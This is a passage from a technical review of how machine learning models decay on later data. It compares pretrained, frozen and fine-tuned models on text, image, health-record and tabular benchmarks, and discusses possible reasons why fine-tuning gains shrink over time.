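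Luu and colleagues also tried continuing GPT-2's pretraining on recent unlabeled text before fine-tuning it on old labels. On the party task, this raised the 2020 score from 48.4 to 50.8, far below the 78.0 from fine-tuning on new labels. On the science task, it raised the score from 57.2 to 66.8, but continuing on the oldest abstracts raised it to 66.4. So nearly all of the gain on the science task came from pretraining on scientific abstracts, regardless of whether they were recent.

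### Losing accuracy and falling behind

A model's score can rise over the years and still fall behind that of a model fine-tuned on newer data. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) measured the change in score and the gap separately. They tracked each model's score over successive later periods, then checked how much better a model fine-tuned on more recent data would have done. They chose four tasks in which the right answer doesn't depend on the date, such as restoring the capital letters in a sentence. All training sets for a task were the same size.

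The table gives their F1 scores for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019. The "old model" was trained on data from the earliest period, and the "new model" on data from the last period before the final test.

| Task | Old model, first later period | Old model, last period | New model, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Restoring capitals in *New York Times* text, 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
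| Judging sentiment in Amazon reviews, 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Identifying a *New York Times* article's subject area, 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The old models' scores rose on two tasks and fell on the other two, but a newer model did better on all four. The old model's score rose on tweets because the tweets had become easier, with every RoBERTa model scoring about 9 to 10 points higher on tweets from 2019 than on those from 2018. On Amazon reviews, a company that tracked only its model's score would see it rise by 4 points and might not notice that a model fine-tuned on newer reviews would score another 5 points higher.

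Agarwal and Nenkova conclude that models built on pretrained representations don't necessarily deteriorate. This is true of the scores they measured, but they tested models only on periods after the training period, because their smallest dataset had 2,000 tweets a year, too few to divide three ways. If a model lost several points immediately after its training period and then stayed level, they would record no deterioration.

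Pretraining helped considerably. Agarwal and Nenkova also trained networks that began with random word representations and so learned only from the task's own data. On newspaper subjects, one of these networks fell from 59.7 to 48.0 over the same years and ended up 20.6 points behind a newly trained one, compared with a gap of 8.4 points for RoBERTa. The ordering among pretrained models was less clear, since BERT, another pretrained language model, benefited more from recent newspaper data than a network with the older GloVe word vectors did.

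RoBERTa's pretraining data overlap in time with all the test periods, so it may have learned changes in language that happened after a model in real use would have been trained. Agarwal and Nenkova think this had little effect, noting that models using GloVe and ELMo, both pretrained on text from before 2016, also scored higher on the last period of Amazon reviews. RoBERTa also got worse on newspaper subjects despite the overlap. These checks make it unlikely that overlap explains everything, but none of them tests RoBERTa on text written after its pretraining. The largest model in the study has 355 million parameters, so the study's results may be a poor guide to the much larger language models that companies fine-tune today.

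### Why Wild-Time's average drop is not typical

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) combined text, images and health records in one benchmark, *Wild-Time*. Its five datasets are school portraits, satellite images, hospital admissions, HuffPost news headlines, and paper titles from the preprint server arXiv. For each dataset, they trained models on data from before a cut-off and tested them on later data. The cut-off for portraits was 1970. For hospital admissions, the models trained on data from 2008 to 2013 and predicted deaths and readmissions from 2014 onwards.

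In Yao and colleagues' benchmark, performance on the later data was on average 20% lower than on examples held out from the training years. This figure doesn't generalize to other datasets, because they included only datasets with a large drop. They would have excluded Luu and colleagues' Yelp task, on which performance fell by about one point over five years. The selection makes sense for a benchmark meant to test remedies, which can only help where models decay. None of the 13 training methods they tried closed the gap.

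Later work has also separated the effect of outdated models from that of harder test data. Iovine and colleagues found that much of the drop in scores on portraits around 1970 occurred because later portraits are difficult even for models trained on them. Wild-Time's cut-off is also 1970, so part of its drop on portraits probably has the same cause. More recently, Thomas and colleagues found that some language models' scores rise over a dataset's years while others fall. A sample of datasets chosen because scores had fallen would miss the rises.

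### A century of school portraits

In July 2026, Holzinger and Colletti published a more complete comparison on the school portraits, which date from 1905 to 2013. Twelve of the models were networks trained only on the portraits, and nine were frozen encoders. The scores, averaged over five seeds, come from a matrix of training cut-offs and one-year test periods.

The table shows some of the results, with accuracies in per cent. Convolutional networks and ResNets detect small visual patterns anywhere in an image, while an MLP has no built-in information about how pixels are arranged. ConvNeXt, CLIP and DINOv3 are pretrained image models. Guessing is right about half the time, so the last column gives the share of each model's lead over 50% that remained on later portraits.

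| Model | In-period score | Future score | Decay | Share of lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 68% |
| Large ResNet | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 65% |
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 69% |
| CLIP, frozen | 73.2 | 64.1 | 9.1 | 61% |
| ImageNet-21k vision transformer, frozen | 72.2 | 61.8 | 10.4 | 53% |
| Small MLP | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 63% |
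| DINOv3, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

The nine frozen encoders lost 7.9 to 10.4 points of accuracy, less than the large convolutional network, which lost 13.7. But on later portraits that network was still right 79.0% of the time, compared with 57.9% to 70.6% for the frozen encoders and 62.3% for the small MLP, which lost the least. A user who needed accurate classifications in later years would have done better with the convolutional network, despite its larger loss.

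Holzinger and Colletti attribute the result to the features the models learn. They mapped the pixels that most affect the convolutional network's predictions and found that these concentrate around the eyes as the training data extend from 1950 to 1970. They argue that such precise features separate the sexes well within a period but lose their meaning as hairstyles, clothing and photography change. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by altering the features. Some of the pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that a model only slightly better than guessing has little accuracy to lose. Eight of the nine frozen encoders lost a larger share of their lead over guessing than the large convolutional network did.

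The losses behind this average also vary widely by training date. When training stopped in 1944, the frozen encoders lost an average of 21.4 points and the convolutional networks 16.7, although the convolutional networks lost more overall. When it stopped in 1978, both groups scored about 4 to 5 points higher on later portraits. The portraits from 1978 were harder than most of those that followed, which fits Iovine and colleagues' finding about that period. For models trained only on portraits from 1905, every in-period accuracy is a multiple of 10%, so those scores are probably based on only a handful of portraits.

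In Holzinger and Colletti's table, the large convolutional network has both the highest in-period score and the highest future score, although they write that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later. With the 1944 cut-off, the model with the best in-period score reached 81.4% on later portraits, only 1.5 points behind the best choice. Their curves of accuracy against elapsed time eventually cross, but by then every model's accuracy is close to chance.

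This comparison includes no fine-tuned encoders, and the prediction layers on the frozen ones have only 770 to about 4,000 weights. Fine-tuning would let the encoder itself learn features specific to the portraits. That might improve its accuracy both in-period and later, or it might make its accuracy decay as fast as the convolutional network's. These results don't show which would happen.

### Product reviews and scientific papers

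Holzinger and Colletti repeated the comparison on a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, using models that predict a review's star rating from its text. They measured the squared error separately for each rating and averaged the results, so rare one-star reviews counted as much as common five-star ones.

All of the text models use frozen encoders. The first group consists of small networks trained on RoBERTa's representations of individual words or word parts. The transformers and recurrent networks in this group use word order, while the simplest networks average these representations. In the second group, a linear layer makes the prediction from a single representation of the whole review.

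| Model | In-period error | Future error | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer on RoBERTa's word representations | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| Small recurrent network on the same | 0.681 | 0.797 | 0.116 |
| Medium recurrent network on the same | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Medium network that ignores word order | 0.757 | 0.834 | 0.077 |
| DeBERTa-v3 with a linear layer | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |
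| RoBERTa with a linear layer | 0.856 | 0.944 | 0.088 |
| ModernBERT with a linear layer | 1.022 | 1.086 | 0.064 |

The recurrent networks decayed most and DeBERTa-v3 least. Even so, the recurrent networks had lower error on later reviews than DeBERTa-v3, and the small transformer had the lowest. When the models had trained on only the first half of 2014, the recurrent networks' average error on later reviews was 1.101, worse than the 0.993 of the networks that ignore word order. With training data up to 2017, the recurrent networks were ahead again, at 0.794 against 0.817. So a more flexible network was a bad choice with six months of training data, but not with several years.

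Decay was smaller and more uniform on papers from arXiv. The models classified each paper into one of seven subjects, such as computer vision or quantum physics, using its title and abstract. Holzinger and Colletti scored them by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score for a subject to a paper on that subject than to a paper on another. The small networks trained on RoBERTa's representations scored between 97.2% and 98.1% in-period and lost between 2.7 and 3.4 points on later papers. Most encoders with a linear layer lost a similar amount.

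The exceptions were DeBERTa-v3, which lost 6.5 points, and ELECTRA, which lost 7.3. They also had the lowest in-period scores, at about 93% and 92%, so on this task the least accurate models decayed most. DeBERTa-v3 had been the steadiest model on Amazon reviews, so a small loss on one dataset does not guarantee a small loss on another.

Wild-Time also includes arXiv papers, and according to Holzinger and Colletti, models lost roughly 20% there. The two arXiv tasks are very different, however. Yao and colleagues gave their models only a title, asked for the paper's main category out of 172, and scored the answers by accuracy. Recognising one of seven broad subjects from a whole abstract is much easier. New research topics can also move papers between neighbouring categories while broad subjects such as physics and computer science remain easy to tell apart. The choice of labels and metric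 can therefore make the same archive look either unstable or almost unchanging.

Many of the "future" texts in this study were already old when developers pretrained the encoders. As Holzinger and Colletti note, the encoder behind most of their arXiv models had learned the field's vocabulary before they trained anything on top of it. A model trained on papers up to 2008 had a small prediction network fitted to those papers, but its word representations came from 2019. This setup may be realistic for someone who adapts a new encoder to an old archive, but not for someone who deploys a model today and uses it for five years.

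### Pretrained models for patient records

The best test on this point comes from Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), who used electronic health records (EHR) from Stanford's hospitals in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*. In their main experiment, they pretrained a model on records from 2009 to 2012 and tested it on patients admitted up to 2021, so the pretraining data contained nothing from the later test years.

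The model treats a patient's history as a sequence of days, each containing codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests. During pretraining, it learned to predict the next day's codes. Guo and colleagues then froze its weights and trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, on the model's representations of patients from the same four years. For comparison, they trained another on hand-built features recording which codes and abnormal test results appeared in a patient's history, and how recently.

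The models predicted four outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, transfer to intensive care, and readmission within 30 days. Guo and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the probability that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't. The comparison model got noticeably worse over time at predicting long stays and intensive care transfers. After five to nine years, its AUROC on these two tasks was about 7% lower, while the pretrained model's was about 3% lower. Replacing logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees gave similar results.

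Readmission was an exception. Between the original years and 2017 to 2021, the pretrained model's AUROC fell by 7.3% and the comparison model's by 4.4%. Even in the original years, the pretrained model had no clear advantage in ranking patients on this task. On the other three tasks, it ranked patients better in both periods.

A model can rank patients well and still give misleading probabilities. If a new treatment halves every patient's risk of dying, the ranking stays the same, so the AUROC barely changes, but the old model's predictions are now about twice the true risk. This poor calibration matters when a hospital acts on any predicted risk above a fixed threshold.

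Pretraining improved calibration less reliably than it improved ranking. Guo and colleagues found mixed calibration results across tasks and years, and warned that the pretrained model could be worse calibrated than the comparison model. They also trained networks of the same design from scratch on each task. The frozen pretrained model did as well as or better than these networks on every measure except calibration for predicting long stays and deaths in 2017 to 2021.

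Guo and colleagues then enlarged the pretraining set from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients. The transformer version ranked patients from 2020 and 2021 better as the set grew. But the larger sets also included more recent records, up to 2019, which may explain some of the improvement.

Health records also change suddenly. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports that prediction performance declined slightly over the years and then fell sharply in October 2015, when the records switched to a new version of the standard diagnosis codes. A model trained on the old codes can fail after such a switch even if patients and treatments stay the same. Guo and colleagues' test period includes October 2015, so the performance loss they measured after five to nine years may combine gradual and sudden change.

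### Tabular foundation models on a kidney registry

In *Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, Campos, Rocha and colleagues tested TabPFN and TabICL, two foundation models for tables, on 19 years of Brazilian kidney patients' records, so their study connects the health results with those for tables. The paper is undated student work on a Universidade Federal de Minas Gerais website and names no journal or conference, so it is best treated as unreviewed.

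The registry covers 67,267 patients from 1997 to 2015. For each test year from 2007 on, the models predicted which patients would die that calendar year. Campos and colleagues retrained the tree ensembles every year on recent data. They did not fine-tune TabPFN and TabICL, but gave them a sample from the same years as context. The two foundation models received at most about 3,000 examples of each outcome, while the trees received all the data left after balancing deaths and survivals.

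As a measure of how well the models identified deaths, the paper gives the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), averaged over several training windows:

| Model | Stable years | 2012 | 2015 | Fall from stable years to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.129 | 38% |
| XGBoost | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.138 | 30% |
| TabPFN | 0.196 | 0.209 | 0.131 | 33% |
| LightGBM | 0.179 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 44% |
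| Random forest | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.084 | 47% |

The foundation models did about as well as XGBoost, the best tree-based model, throughout. XGBoost was slightly ahead in 2015, but its lead of 0.007 over TabPFN is too small to show that trees cope better with change. All the scores fell that year, when the registry ended follow-up early and the recorded death rate dropped from about 10% to 4.2%. PR-AUC falls automatically when an outcome becomes rarer, because random guessing scores about 0.10 at a 10% death rate and 0.042 at 4.2%. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating precision as if the outcome were always as common as in the training years.

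The foundation models were less well calibrated. The average gap between predicted and actual death rates was 0.215 for TabPFN and 0.263 for TabICL, compared with 0.180 for XGBoost and 0.089 for the random forest. The training method probably explains much of these gaps. All the models learned from data in which half the patients died, and the paper describes no correction. If the true death rate is 10%, a model that had learned the balanced data perfectly would give an average patient a predicted risk of around 50%. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how calibration changes over time, or of how these models behave with unbalanced data.

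Campos and colleagues also report that TabICL was the best at ranking patients by how soon they would die, despite its poor calibration. After a correction for patients whose follow-up ended early, TabICL scored 0.542 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. The other models scored between 0.377 and 0.445, worse than guessing, although all of them scored above 0.5 without the correction. For a version of TabPFN designed to handle change over time, one table gives an average of 0.433, but the yearly values in another average 0.56. The F1 scores for 2015 also differ between tables. XGBoost scores 0.164 and TabICL 0.109 in one, but they score 0.149 and 0.166 in another that seems to describe the same setting. Until someone resolves these differences, the paper's ranking of the models is unreliable.

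In one experiment, Campos and colleagues set 11 medication columns to zero for all patients, and the F1 of every standard model rose, from 0.141 to 0.201 for TabPFN and from 0.149 to 0.181 for XGBoost. This is a clue to why the models failed in 2015. They had apparently relied on medication records that became misleading when the registry changed how it collected data. Yearly retraining didn't prevent this because the last training year still followed the old recording practice.

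### Comparisons with and without fine-tuning

Most of these studies lack the comparison needed to measure how much fine-tuning helps. Luu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 in all their task experiments, and Agarwal and Nenkova compared fine-tuned models only with other trained models. Holzinger and Colletti kept every pretrained model frozen, as did Guo and colleagues. Campos and colleagues used only in-context learning.

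Rubachev and colleagues' study included both fine-tuned and unmodified versions of TabPFNv2, and other researchers have compared the same two versions of CLIP on satellite images. For patient records, Guo and colleagues froze their model partly because it took less computing power. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning all of a model's weights doesn't always help, particularly on shifted data, but list its effect on their own model as an open question.

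## Why might a fine-tuning gain shrink on later data?

A fine-tuning gain shrinks on later data when the fine-tuned model decays more than the same pretrained model would have without fine-tuning. With decay measured from the random-split score,

gain on later data = gain on the random split − extra decay

where the extra decay is the decay of the fine-tuned model minus the decay of the model without fine-tuning. Suppose the pretrained model scores 72% on the random split and 69% on later data, a decay of 3 points, and fine-tuning raises the random-split score to 78%, a gain of 6 points. The table shows four things that could then happen.

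| What happens to the gain | Fine-tuned model, later data | Its decay | Extra decay | Gain on later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | 75% | 3 points | 0 | 6 points |
| Shrinks | 71% | 7 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| Vanishes | 69% | 9 points | 6 points | 0 |
| Reverses | 67% | 11 points | 8 points | −2 points |

The fine-tuned model gets worse over time in every row, even the one where its gain persists. Its decline alone therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning was worthwhile.

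The size of the extra decay also depends on the metric. Suppose a model predicts the logarithm of house prices with an RMSE of 0.20 without fine-tuning and 0.15 with it, and neither version is too high or too low on average. If every log price then rises by 0.20, both versions predict 0.20 too low on average. Their RMSEs become √(0.20² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.283 and √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25, so the gain falls from 0.05 to 0.033. But the gain in mean squared error is 0.0175 both before and after. Some of the shrinkage in an RMSE gain can therefore come from an error that both versions share, even if fine-tuning did no harm.

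Several mechanisms could make a fine-tuned model degrade more over time than the original, but researchers have tested few of them directly. The best evidence from fine-tuned models tested on later data comes from satellite images and concerns distorted features. The attention analysis of TabPFNv2 used only random splits. The other explanations rely on evidence from models trained from scratch or from other kinds of shift, or on reasoning alone.

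### Sharper retrieval of old rows

TabPFNv2 predicts partly by looking up similar training rows. In its last layer, it compares the test row with each training row i and gives that row an attention weight w_i. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Rubachev and colleagues wanted to know how well these weights alone identify training rows with the right label, so they ignored the rest of the model's output and predicted a weighted average of the training labels:

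ŷ = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + … + w_n y_n

For classification, they instead summed the weights supporting each class. The table compares these predictions, before and after fine-tuning, with those of the whole fine-tuned model. The results come from a single random seed.

| Dataset | Weights alone, before | Weights alone, after | Whole model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (RMSE) | 0.473 | 0.407 | 0.382 |
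| House (RMSE) | 3.404 | 3.313 | 2.960 |
| Diamond (RMSE) | 0.183 | 0.155 | 0.127 |
| Pol (RMSE) | 6.845 | 3.165 | 2.801 |
| Churn (accuracy) | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
| Adult (accuracy) | 0.856 | 0.872 | 0.872 |

Fine-tuning improved the weights on all six datasets. After fine-tuning, a plain weighted vote was about as accurate as the whole model on Adult and Churn, although the improvement on Churn was only about 20 of 2,000 test rows.

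They also measured how concentrated the weights are, using normalised entropy:

H = −(w_1 ln w_1 + … + w_n ln w_n) / ln n

The entropy H is 1 when all training rows get the same weight and 0 when one row gets all the weight. With 10,000 training rows, spreading the weight evenly over 100 of them gives an H of 0.5. On California, Adult and Diamond, fine-tuning lowered the entropy for 80% to 100% of the test rows. On House and Pol, it raised the entropy for about 70% to 80% of the test rows, but most of the improvement in accuracy came from the rows where entropy fell. On Churn, however, entropy hardly changed, and the largest improvements were not on the rows where it fell most.

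Even before fine-tuning, TabPFNv2 resembled a retrieval-based model. Its improvements over a plain neural network on the academic tables correlated at 0.89 with those of ModernNCA, which uses retrieval. The correlation with MLP-PLR, which performs about as well but does no retrieval, was only 0.53.

Retrieval can go wrong when labels change over time. If f_t(x) is the expected label for input x at time t, then averaging the labels of otherwise identical rows from times t_1, …, t_n gives an expected error at time u of

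Σ w_i × (f_{t_i}(x) − f_u(x))

If house prices rise by about 1% of their current level each month and the retrieved sales are 12 months old on average, the prediction will be about 12% too low. Concentrating the weights on fewer rows changes this error only if it also changes their average age. Fine-tuning would cause extra decay only if it favoured older rows, relied on so few rows that chance mattered more, or learned a kind of similarity that later stopped being useful. For example, during a boom it might learn that flats in unfinished buildings sell for as much as flats in finished ones, and keep treating the two as alike after buyers have become more cautious.

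The results for Moscow property prices only partly fit this explanation. Fine-tuning raised TabPFNv2's average error on all five subsamples of that table, by 4% to 18%. But ModernNCA also relies on old sales, and its error averaged only about 4% higher than the plain network's, compared with 11% for TabPFNv2 without fine-tuning and 21% with it. So old labels alone can't explain why TabPFNv2 did so badly.

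Rubachev and colleagues didn't repeat the attention analysis on TabReD, though that would be a good test. If fine-tuning improved the attention weights as much for later rows as for held-out rows from the training dates, sharper retrieval would be an unlikely cause of extra decay. Another test would keep the fine-tuned weights but give the model newer labelled rows as context. If it still did worse than the original model with the same rows, the age of the retrieved labels couldn't be the whole problem.

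### Distorted features

Fine-tuning may also damage what a model learned in pretraining. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed how this can happen in a model simple enough to analyse:

f(x) = v · Bx

The matrix B turns the input x into a few features, and the vector v, called the head, combines them into a prediction. Pretraining has produced a good B, while v starts out random or zero. Training with a frozen encoder changes only v, while full fine-tuning also changes B.

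For a training row x with label y, a step of fine-tuning with learning rate η adds the following to B:

2η × (y − v · Bx) × v xᵀ

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and the gradient step leaves Bu unchanged. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs like those in the training data, but not the features in directions the training data lack, and the same head has to work for both.

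Suppose, for example, that the true label is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and that pretraining has found the feature x₁ + x₂, so B = (1, 1). Multiplying this feature by 2 gives the correct label. In all the training rows, x₂ happens to be 0.

With B frozen, training gives v = 2, and the model is right everywhere. With full fine-tuning starting from v = 0, both v and the first entry of B change, but the second entry stays at 1. For very small steps, v² − B₁² keeps its starting value of −1. Training stops when the model fits the data, which requires vB₁ = 2. Together, these equations give B₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25, so the model predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. This fits the training data exactly, but for a later row with x₁ = x₂ = 1 the model predicts 3.25 instead of 4. Stopping earlier would increase this error, because v starts at 0 and reaches 1.25 only at the end of training.

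Kumar and colleagues proved a general version. If L is the fine-tuned model's mean squared error on data from the new distribution, then at every moment of training

√L ≥ √σ × [ (c/√k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here σ is the smallest mean square of the new inputs in any direction, k is the number of features, and ‖w‖ is the length of the true weight vector. The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how far the pretrained features extend into directions missing from the training data. The error of the pretrained features is ε, and φ measures how wrong the head is at the start. The bound is highest when the features are good (small ε) and the head starts far from the right answer (large φ).

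They then compared full fine-tuning with frozen encoders on ten image shifts. The table shows fine-tuning's accuracy gains over the frozen encoder, in points, for six of these shifts. The extra decay is the first gain minus the second.

| Fine-tuned on → tested on | Gain on ordinary test data | Gain on shifted data | Extra decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 5.5 | 9.6 | −4.1 |
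| ImageNet → ImageNetV2, a close replica | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Animal groups → the same groups with other species | 0.6 | −4.4 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL, another photo collection | 5.5 | −2.7 | 8.2 |
| Satellite images, North America → Africa and Europe | 7.4 | −4.6 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-R | 2.0 | −18.2 | 20.2 |

Fine-tuning kept its advantage over frozen encoders on the two close replicas but did worse on the other four. Over all ten shifts, the frozen encoders averaged 66.2% and the fine-tuned models 59.3%. With a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning was better on the new species too, scoring 71% against 66%. This would be expected if the weaker model had fewer good features for fine-tuning to damage.

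The measured changes in the features support the theory less strongly. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary test images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of shifted images moved less, as predicted, but only slightly. In the simple model, they wouldn't change at all in the missing directions.

### Satellite images from later years

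The satellite result in that table comes from images of other continents, so it doesn't measure change over time. Other researchers have split the same collection, FMoW, by date, training on images from 2002 to 2013 and testing on later ones.

Time does affect accuracy on these images. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that introduced this split, compared models trained on the older images with models trained on an equally large mixture, half of it from 2013 to 2018. On the same later test images, the models trained on the mixture had higher average accuracy and much higher accuracy in their worst region. The accuracy of the models trained only on older images fell most in 2017, the final test year.

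But Miller and colleagues didn't find the kind of damage from fine-tuning that Kumar and colleagues found. Their fine-tuned models stayed on the same line as other models, for both average accuracy and accuracy in the worst region, on either set of images. CLIP models with a frozen encoder were also close to the line, so whichever version of a model is more accurate on old images should also be more accurate on later ones.

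*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) compared CLIP with and without fine-tuning on the time-based split. Without fine-tuning, CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a description of each class, so it needs no labelled examples. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on older images from 28.0% to 73.3%, and worst-region accuracy on later images from 23.8% to 46.0%. The difference between these gains doesn't show how much the benefit shrank over time, because they use different accuracy measures. Still, the 22-point gain shows that fine-tuning clearly helped on later images too.

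The two sets of results are compatible. CLIP learned from web images, and Miller and colleagues think few of these are satellite views, so CLIP may have had few useful features for fine-tuning to distort. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, had access to encoders pretrained on unlabelled satellite images. Images taken a few years later may also differ less from the training images than images from another continent do.

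Two 2025 papers report conflicting results on how general the problem is. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* compared seven ways of fine-tuning on six image domains. On data from other domains, frozen encoders scored lowest, at about 61%, and full fine-tuning highest, at about 73%. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* reports that CLIP models were consistently more robust, including on later satellite images, when limits were placed on how far fine-tuning could change their outputs. This suggests that some of those changes were harmful. However, according to the paper, the satellite test images differ in both date and country, so the benefit may not come from handling time better.

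Distortion is a less likely explanation for TabPFNv2. The theory applies when the head starts far from the right answer, but TabPFNv2's pretrained head already predicts well before fine-tuning. The theory also concerns kinds of input missing from the training data, whereas under gradual change later inputs mostly resemble that data, at least at first. It doesn't cover changes in the relation between inputs and labels, so keeping the pretrained features intact wouldn't be enough if that relation changed.

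A direct test would compare fine-tuned models with frozen encoders on data from progressively later periods. If the gain shrinks because fine-tuning distorts pretrained features, frozen encoders should eventually do better, and sooner when their pretrained features are better. If frozen encoders stayed equally far behind or fell further behind, even on very different later inputs, distortion would not be the cause.

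### Cues that stop working

A fine-tuned model can also learn a pattern that holds during the training period but not later. For example, a task might have two equally common classes and two cues whose errors are independent. The first cue identifies the right class 85% of the time in every period. The second is right 95% of the time during training but only 60% later.

When the cues disagree during training, the second is more likely to be right, so the best classifier for that period follows it. That classifier is 95% accurate on a random split and 60% accurate on later data, while a model that follows the first cue is 85% accurate on both. If fine-tuning moved a model from the first cue to the second, accuracy would rise by 10 points on the random split but fall by 25 on later data. More training data from the same period would only strengthen the evidence for the second cue, which is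 less accurate later.

Temporary cues could explain the shrinkage without distorted features or memorised examples, and real datasets certainly contain such cues. On the kidney registry, removing the medication columns improved every standard model's predictions for the period after data collection changed. But those models included TabPFN without fine-tuning and trees retrained each year, so a model can pick up temporary cues without fine-tuning. Holzinger and Colletti also suspected that networks had picked up visual cues in school portraits, but those networks were trained from scratch.

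A temporary cue can explain a shrinking gain only if fine-tuning makes the model rely on that cue more. If both versions relied on it equally, both would decay equally and the gain would remain. It seems plausible that fine-tuning increases this reliance, because it reinforces whatever predicts labels in the training period, while the original TabPFNv2 learned from synthetic tables how to use columns. No one has measured this difference on later data.

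To test whether fine-tuning makes a model rely more on temporary cues, researchers could shuffle one column at a time among held-out rows from the training dates and record how much the error rises with and without fine-tuning. They could separately identify the columns whose relation to the label later changed. If fine-tuning hadn't increased the model's reliance on those columns, temporary cues would not explain its extra decay.

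### Memorised exceptions

Some training rows are hard to predict because their labels are wrong or because something unrecorded affected them. If trained for long enough, a model with enough capacity can fit these exceptions as well as the general patterns. This helps if the test data contain near-copies of those rows, and can hurt otherwise.

A fine-tuning gain can shrink on later data even if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Suppose 20% of the rows in a random test set have a near-copy in the training data. A model that has learned only the general rule is right on 80% of the test rows. One that has also memorised exceptions is right on 100% of the near-copies but 78% of the rest, for an average of 82.4%, so its gain on the random split is 2.4 points. On later data with no near-copies, it scores 78% while the first model still scores 80%, so the gain becomes a loss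 of 2 points.

The evidence for memorisation comes mainly from models trained from scratch, such as those that did poorly on TabReD after long training. Those training recipes also alter the rows, so the poor results can't be attributed to memorisation alone.

There is some evidence against ordinary overfitting in TabPFNv2. Rubachev and colleagues mention an earlier study in which fully fine-tuning the first TabPFN overfitted, but report that they didn't see this with TabPFNv2. But a validation set from a random split can contain near-copies of training rows too, so memorisation might raise the validation score and go unnoticed.

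Kumar and colleagues cite work by Andreassen and others in which accuracy on familiar data kept rising throughout fine-tuning while accuracy on shifted data levelled off. The gain on shifted data therefore became a smaller share of the gain on familiar data, though levelling off is less harmful than the decline that memorisation could cause. Accuracy on shifted data would also level off if later training taught the model rules that apply only to the familiar data.

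Removing near-copies from the random test set would help distinguish these possibilities. If the gain on the random split then fell to about its level on later data, memorisation would be a good explanation. If the gain hardly changed, the cause would have to be something else.

### Stopping and tuning on the wrong data

Rubachev and colleagues used the validation set to decide when to stop fine-tuning and to choose among ten learning rates spanning a hundredfold range. The stopping point and learning rate largely determine how far the weights move from their pretrained values. If the validation data are more like the training period than the future, this procedure may select a model that has adapted too closely to the past.

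Kumar and colleagues tested how much this matters on their image shifts by choosing each method's settings on the shifted test data, which no developer could do in practice. Fine-tuning improved from 59.3% to 61.3%, and the frozen encoders from 66.2% to 67.1%. The gap narrowed only from 6.9 points to 5.8, so poor choices of stopping point and learning rate explain little of the loss in those experiments. This may not apply to gradual change, where the shift is smaller and the relation between inputs and labels may also change.

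Even validation data from just before the test period can apparently be a poor guide to test performance. In TabReD, Rubachev and colleagues put the validation data between the training and test periods, yet fine-tuning still made test predictions worse on all five subsamples of Moscow property prices. If fine-tuning had clearly raised the validation error too, early stopping should have kept a model close to the original. Fine-tuning therefore probably helped, or at least did little harm, in the validation period and then hurt in the test period. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this, because the validation set has 4,827 rows.

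The satellite images would allow a more direct test. According to *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024), the time-based version of FMoW has 19,915 images from 2013 to 2016 and 22,108 from 2016 to 2018. Researchers could fine-tune a model on the images from before 2013, choose its settings once with held-out images from those same years and once with the 2013 to 2016 images, and compare the results on the 2016 to 2018 images. If the extra decay were the same in both cases, the choice of validation data would not explain it.

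### Small samples

The gain may also be small on later data for reasons unrelated to time, such as having too few rows to learn from. Using random splits, where time plays no part, Rubachev and colleagues repeatedly halved the training sets of four academic tables. They found that fine-tuning helped more on larger training sets, most clearly on House and Adult. On small ones, the benefit was often too small to distinguish from chance.

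The TabReD subsamples are small too. The table below gives the average effect of fine-tuning over the five subsamples of each dataset. For error, a negative number is an improvement.

| TabReD table | Training rows | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures | 9,708 | −6.2% error |
| Shop offers | 8,403 | +2.8 points |
| Cooking times | 5,208 | −0.2% error |
| Grocery delivery times | 4,484 | −0.4% error |
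| Insurance sales | 3,344 | +0.4 points |
| Moscow property prices | 2,551 | +9.0% error |
| Loan defaults | 1,436 | +1.1 points |
| Travel times | 1,014 | −0.1% error |

The figure for cooking times leaves out one subsample on which TabPFNv2 failed badly without fine-tuning and recovered with it.

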